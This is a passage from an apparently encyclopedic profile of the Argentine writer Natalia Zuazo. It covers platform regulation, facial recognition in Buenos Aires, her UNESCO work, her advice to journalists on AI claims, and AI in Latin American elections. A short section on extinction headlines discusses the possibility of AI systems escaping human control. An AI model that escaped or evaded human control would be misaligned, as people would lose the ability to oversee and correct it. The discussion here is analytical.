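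UNESCO defined the idea more precisely in its *Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms*, which it adopted in 2023 after consulting people in 134 countries. OBSERVACOM's *Institucionalidad para la regulación de grandes plataformas digitales*, a 2026 report on four South American countries, sets out the definitions. Under self-regulation, bodies outside the state, such as independent auditors or social media councils, supervise the rules. Under statutory regulation, one or more independent regulators take the final decisions. Under co-regulation, which lies between the two, the state gives legal force to a code of conduct, or the industry and other interested groups share the regulator's role with public authorities.

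For example, a platform, universities, civil society groups and the regulator might agree on a code for removing posts, which a law would make binding. A user whose post was removed would complain first to the company and then to a joint body, which would check whether the company had followed the code and explained its decision. If the company kept breaking the code, the regulator could penalise it, and either side could go to court.

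The most serious objection is that a government would use such a system to silence its critics. People on the left share this worry. The journalist Mariana Moyano called her essay in Ramos's collection "When progressives ask for censorship, it is because the right is winning". In the collection by Linares and colleagues, the communication consultant Luciano Galup points out that civil society groups are not neutral either. He describes how Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation, gave a rating of false to an article about the consequences of a loan agreement with the International Monetary Fund. He considered the article an opinion, and thought the rating amounted to censorship because it limited the article's circulation. He preferred an arrangement in Uruguay that brought media, professionals and universities together, which at least gave some balance.

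Zuazo in effect replies that companies nobody elected already decide what people may post. That is true, but a state, unlike a company, can imprison people, so giving it part of the decision requires additional protections. UNESCO's guidelines contain several. Under these, regulators should examine the platforms' systems for moderating content, not judge whether particular posts are legal. They should be independent of the government and answer mainly to the legislature, and courts should be able to review what they do. Staff should wait a reasonable time before working for companies they regulated.

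UNESCO's guidelines take inspiration from broadcasting regulation. OBSERVACOM's 2026 report says this comparison needs more careful handling, a reservation that is also relevant to Zuazo's reasoning. Radio and television stations choose what they transmit, and there are few enough of them for a regulator to follow, while platforms mostly carry what their users write, in quantities no regulator could review. The comparison works better for the ranking of posts, which the company controls.

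### Latin America in 2025 and 2026

Very little of this had become law by 2025. *Gobernanza de plataformas digitales* (Capurro Robles, Gómez and colleagues, 2025), a study for UNESCO focused on seven countries, found no comprehensive platform rules in any of them. Brazil had gone furthest, with several bills before its Congress, and the others were at a very early stage. Most audiovisual regulators could supervise television and radio but had no specific power over platforms, even to ask them for information.

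The regulators' independence was often weak as well, which makes the censorship objection much stronger in practice than UNESCO's guidelines make it seem. Argentine law requires a board with several members to run ENACOM, the national communications regulator, but Capurro Robles and colleagues found a single government-appointed administrator in charge. In Mexico, the government had decided to dissolve the Federal Telecommunications Institute, whose autonomy the constitution had guaranteed. It then proposed a telecommunications law that would have let an executive agency block platforms. Critics called the clause censorship, and the government dropped it before the law passed in July 2025.

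Brazil has since moved ahead with regulation, mainly through its courts and Congress. In June 2025 the Supreme Court widened platforms' liability for what users post, and in September one of the bills, on protecting children online, became law. Both are closer to statutory regulation than to Zuazo's proposal. The main bill on platforms, number 2630 of 2020, has not become law. Brazil's electoral court has taken an approach more like a partnership, according to OBSERVACOM. In 2019 it set up a programme of agreements with companies including Meta, Google and TikTok to monitor false or manipulated content during elections. Zuazo recommends a similar combination of state rules and broad participation for artificial intelligence, according to International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy.

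Elsewhere, public bodies mostly use what Capurro Robles and colleagues call non-statutory practices, such as media literacy campaigns, requests for information, recommendations and voluntary agreements. These are quick to arrange and pose little threat to free speech. But a company that ignores them usually faces no legal consequence, so it still makes the final decision on its own rules, as it did when Zuazo and OBSERVACOM objected in 2019.

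## Artificial intelligence, elections and advisory work, 2020 to 2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a larger part of Zuazo's work since 2020, although she had doubts about the term. That year, while describing how Facebook and Google were developing software to sort users' posts, she told Linares and colleagues that she would rather speak of "increasingly automated decisions". People who think of software as making decisions are more likely to ask who is responsible, what data the decision used and where to complain, much as teachers in Washington did about IMPACT.

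The phrase suits software that rejects a job application or picks out a face better than it suits a chatbot, which can draft an essay without deciding anything about anyone. By 2023 Zuazo was using the more common "artificial intelligence", with reservations. Zuazo (2023), in *Periodismo e inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, repeats the researcher Kate Crawford's view that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent. "Artificial" hides the minerals, electricity and cooling water that the servers need. "Intelligent" encourages people to treat machines as human and to forget that other people chose the data the machines learned from.

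### Facial recognition in Buenos Aires

In 2020, Zuazo said that hardly anyone minded the facial recognition system Buenos Aires had started using in April 2019. The system compared faces on cameras in the streets and the underground with a national list of people wanted by the courts, and alerted the police when it found a match.

Even an accurate system makes many mistakes if it checks everyone who walks past. Suppose it compares a million faces a day and wrongly matches one in 10,000, producing 100 false alarms. If 20 wanted people also walk past and the system catches them all, five out of six alerts are still wrong. The list of wanted people also contained errors. In 2019 the police held a man for six days because the list had his identity number instead of a namesake's.

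The city switched the system off in 2020, when people began wearing masks during the pandemic. The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, a digital rights group, then led a collective lawsuit against it. During the case, the court learned that the city had asked the national identity registry for biometric data more than nine million times, although the wanted list held only tens of thousands of names. The city denied misusing the data. In September 2022, a judge ruled that the system was unconstitutional. According to Zuazo, the judge cited the false positives and the city's duty to assess how the system affected personal data.

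An appeals court upheld the ruling in April 2023. Neither court banned the technology permanently, so the city could bring it back with proper safeguards. The city government that took office that December has said it wants to do so.

Zuazo was right that few people objected, but a few were enough in court. The case also meets her test for a scandal that matters, because it forced a change. It did not settle whether a city should check everyone's face if the system made no mistakes.

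### Work for UNESCO

Zuazo has been a consultant on digital technology and AI to UNESCO's regional office in Montevideo since 2019. By October 2025 Müller was calling her a senior consultant. Her documented work there is mostly training journalists and writing for them. In her 2019 manual, the basis of the Knight Center course, she tells reporters to cover the context of a technology story, how the technology works, the law and the effects on society.

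The office says it has trained more than 10,000 journalists and other media workers since 2018, with partners including the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the International Federation of Journalists. That figure covers the whole programme and doesn't measure how many people Zuazo taught or how they used the training.

UNESCO published her 2023 paper as number 25 in the office's series of discussion papers, with the usual notice that the opinions are the author's own. Zuazo based it partly on interviews in May 2023 with digital editors, heads of innovation and technology reporters. She chose them to show a variety of uses, so the paper gives a good idea of what Latin American newsrooms were trying but not of how common those uses were.

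By the end of 2023, Zuazo also sat on the advisory committee of the Forum for Information and Democracy and had consulted for the digital rights groups Access Now and Privacy International. She had also worked for Argentina's Agency for Access to Public Information, which enforces the country's data protection law.

The standard she relies on most is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 states adopted in November 2021. It calls for governments to pass rules that protect human rights at every stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement, and it rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance. It is not a treaty, and states face no penalty for ignoring it. UNESCO has also drawn up a method for assessing how ready a country's laws, society, economy, education and infrastructure are for AI, but a government that completes the assessment does not have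 to change anything.

Zuazo makes the recommendation more useful by turning its principles into questions a reporter could put to an official. Is the tool proportionate to its purpose? Is a person or organisation legally responsible for it? Do people know when an algorithm has affected their rights, and can they argue their case to a staff member who has the power to change the decision? Her table covers eight of the recommendation's ten principles, leaving out sustainability and shared governance. The omissions are odd because she discusses AI's water and energy use a few pages earlier and later recommended shared governance to electoral authorities.

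### Questions for companies that sell AI

Zuazo argues that most AI news comes from the marketing departments of the companies that sell AI. Her main advice is to ask what data a system learned from and how its makers tested it.

She gives the example of Salta, a province in northern Argentina, whose government announced a system, based on a Microsoft model, that it said could predict teenage pregnancy. Zuazo had written about it in 2018. In her account, the model gave almost the same answer whatever data it learned from, and it stigmatised girls in poor and indigenous communities. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found, more specifically, that the test data included near copies of the training data. A high score on such a test shows that the model remembers cases it has already seen, but is little evidence that it can make accurate predictions about girls who were not in the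 data.

She also warns reporters not to accept an overall accuracy figure. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It was about equally accurate for black and white defendants, yet it produced twice as many false positives for black defendants. (Zuazo mentions this while discussing facial recognition, but COMPAS works from questionnaires and criminal records, not faces.)

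The two findings are compatible. Take two groups of 100 defendants, and suppose the software is right about 70 people in each. In the first group 50 people reoffend, and the software wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who don't, or 40 per cent. In the second group 30 people reoffend, and it wrongly flags 14 of the 70 who don't, or 20 per cent. The software is equally accurate for both groups, but it is twice as likely to wrongly flag a person who doesn't reoffend if they are in the first. So Zuazo is right to treat performance across different groups as the most important question.

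Her vocabulary is less reliable. She calls recommendation systems and voice assistants "weak" AI, and systems built on neural networks "general or strong" AI. Most researchers use "general" for a system that could match people at almost any intellectual task, and many of the recommendation systems she calls weak also use neural networks.

The paper also updates *Los dueños de internet*. Zuazo still names the Club of Five as the companies able to build AI on a large scale, but adds OpenAI and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. To show the cost, she cites an estimate that Google spent 10 to 20 million dollars training one language model. This figure understates the barrier to entry, since OpenAI's chief executive said the same year that GPT-4 had cost more than 100 million.

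She advises newsrooms to build and use local tools where they can, so that they keep control over how they produce news. Yet most of the tools listed at the end of the paper are products from companies such as Google, Adobe, OpenAI and Meta. One exception is a free transcription program written by the fact-checkers at Chequeado. As in her advice to political campaigns, she recommends what works now while hoping for more independent alternatives.

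### Extinction headlines and human control

No statement by Zuazo about AI from 2026 has been found, nor one from any year on whether people could lose control of it. The closest is a passage in the 2023 paper about what she calls the science fiction narrative. Her examples are headlines about AI possibly causing human extinction or leaving us without jobs. She objects that they present technology as acting by itself and leave out the people who create it, apply it and profit from it. She also thinks they keep readers from understanding the technology and doing something about it.

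This is reasonable advice for a headline writer, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. A company can be entirely responsible for a system it can't control, just as an owner is responsible for a dog that has slipped its lead. Treating unemployment as science fiction is also strange, because Zuazo complains elsewhere in the paper that too few stories cover the problems workers face as AI spreads.

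Other parts of the paper give some support to taking loss of control more seriously. Zuazo quotes Álvaro Soto, the director of Chile's national AI centre, who said nobody yet understood why models developed such advanced abilities when trained on more data, and urged caution in using them. She also cites the Montevideo Declaration of March 2023, in which more than 30 researchers and specialists from the region called for ways to detect unacceptable risks early and even suspend the technology. A government with those powers would be better prepared for a system that escaped control, whether or not Zuazo had that in mind.

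### The Panama workshop

Zuazo attended a workshop in Panama on 20 and 21 May 2025 as the regional expert, at the invitation of International IDEA. According to International IDEA's *Lessons on AI from Latin America to the world #5*, the workshop brought together civil society organisations, technical experts and more than 17 electoral management bodies, the authorities that organise elections.

The participants discussed regulation and AI systems already in use, including chatbots at Mexico's electoral institute and facial recognition in Colombia. Zuazo advised states to centre their rules on human rights and base them on international standards, such as those of UNESCO and the Organization of American States. She wanted companies, civil society and other interested groups to take part, much as she had proposed for platforms.

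International IDEA recommends starting from common standards because AI systems usually work the same way across the world and separate national rules could overlap or conflict. It also recommends that countries first review their existing laws on discrimination, elections, personal data and content moderation. For instance, a data protection law might already forbid a party from feeding stolen health records into an AI system to choose its targets. It warns against well-meant laws that nobody applies, which it considers worse than poor regulation.

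The electoral authorities agreed that disinformation was the most important challenge AI posed to elections, but their means of dealing with it were very unequal. Mexico and Brazil had direct channels to companies such as Meta and Google, while the Dominican Republic, Panama and Bolivia had no regular contact with them. Bolivia was due to hold a general election three months later.

International IDEA proposes that the region's authorities approach the companies as a bloc. This should help small countries most, since a platform has less to lose by ignoring Panama than by ignoring Brazil. But a common channel could also make it easier for governments that control their electoral authorities to get criticism removed, so the bloc would need rules about what its members may ask for.

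An electoral authority with a contact at a company still can't see how the platform works. International IDEA's *Lessons on AI from Francophone and Lusophone Africa to the world #6* covers the last workshop of the series, held in Dakar that autumn. Participants said that platforms keep their ranking and moderation systems largely closed, so officials can't tell which election posts the software promotes or suppresses. Zuazo had made the same complaint about Facebook in 2018.

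### Who paid for it

Microsoft and OpenAI supported the Panama workshop as well as the one in Dakar. According to International IDEA's *AI for Electoral Actors*, the two companies' joint Societal Resilience Fund paid for the project, which covered all five workshops. They had committed the money under a 2024 agreement among technology companies to combat deceptive uses of AI in elections. International IDEA's *Building electoral resilience from Africa to Latin America for the artificial-intelligence era* lists only Microsoft and OpenAI as funders of the project.

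Zuazo was therefore advising public authorities at an event that a member of her Club of Five had partly funded. There is no sign that this softened her advice, since she asked states to make rules rather than leave the matter to the companies. But funding can also influence which subjects come up. The published summary covers training, cooperation with platforms and regulation, but not whether the companies are too large.

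In her written introduction to the October 2025 podcast with Zuazo, Müller argues that private companies develop and control most AI, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for its effect on elections. She adds that AI could also make elections more efficient and help counter threats that AI itself creates. These are the host's views, and the introduction does not include Zuazo's replies. Zuazo makes a similar argument about private control in *Los dueños de internet*, but that isn't enough to attribute Müller's other points to her.

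### How much AI has changed elections

In 2023 Zuazo wrote that generative AI made it possible to create and spread disinformation on an unprecedented scale. She also expected AI to help detect disinformation, but warned that tools for spotting AI-made content had a wide margin of error.

The evidence so far supports her claims about detection more than her claims about scale. Becker Castellaro, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity*, studied the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico for International IDEA and the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university. They found only isolated and limited uses of AI, which mostly added to confusion and reinforced stories already circulating. There was still no quick and accurate way to identify AI-made content.

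They argue that the effect is small partly because the supply of false stories was never the main constraint. People look for false stories that confirm what they already believe, especially if they distrust institutions or identify strongly with a party. If a voter already sees more such stories than she can read, a thousand more make little difference. It matters more whether politicians and popular accounts spread them.

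Becker Castellaro and colleagues say that it is nearly impossible to isolate the effect of AI on an election, so a small measured effect may partly reflect the difficulty of measuring it. They also suggest that the technology companies' 2024 agreement may have helped to prevent misuse, but International IDEA's training project received its funding under that agreement, so outside evidence would be more convincing.

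Argentina had a prominent case just before the Panama workshop. Latinoamérica21, a political analysis site, reports that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) attributed false messages to former president Mauricio Macri and others in May 2025. On the eve of the city of Buenos Aires's legislative election, a fake Macri announced that his party's leading candidate was withdrawing and asked people to vote for a rival. She finished about 14 points behind that rival, too wide a gap for the video to explain. But there was very little time to correct the lie before people voted, which could matter in a closer race.

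The harm to individual candidates is clearer than the harm to election results. Becker Castellaro and colleagues found that people used AI to make degrading content, often without consent, and disproportionately targeted women and LGBTQIA+ candidates. Such content can drive someone out of politics even if it changes no votes. AI also affects elections by ranking posts on social networks, which was Zuazo's concern in 2018. Counting deepfakes does not measure that effect.

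Many of the global and regional AI policies reviewed in the same study call for human oversight and transparency, but most neglect election manipulation, the amplification of harmful posts, abuse aimed at women and the money people make from disinformation. A government that started from international standards, as Zuazo advised in Panama, would probably still have to write much of the law on those subjects itself.
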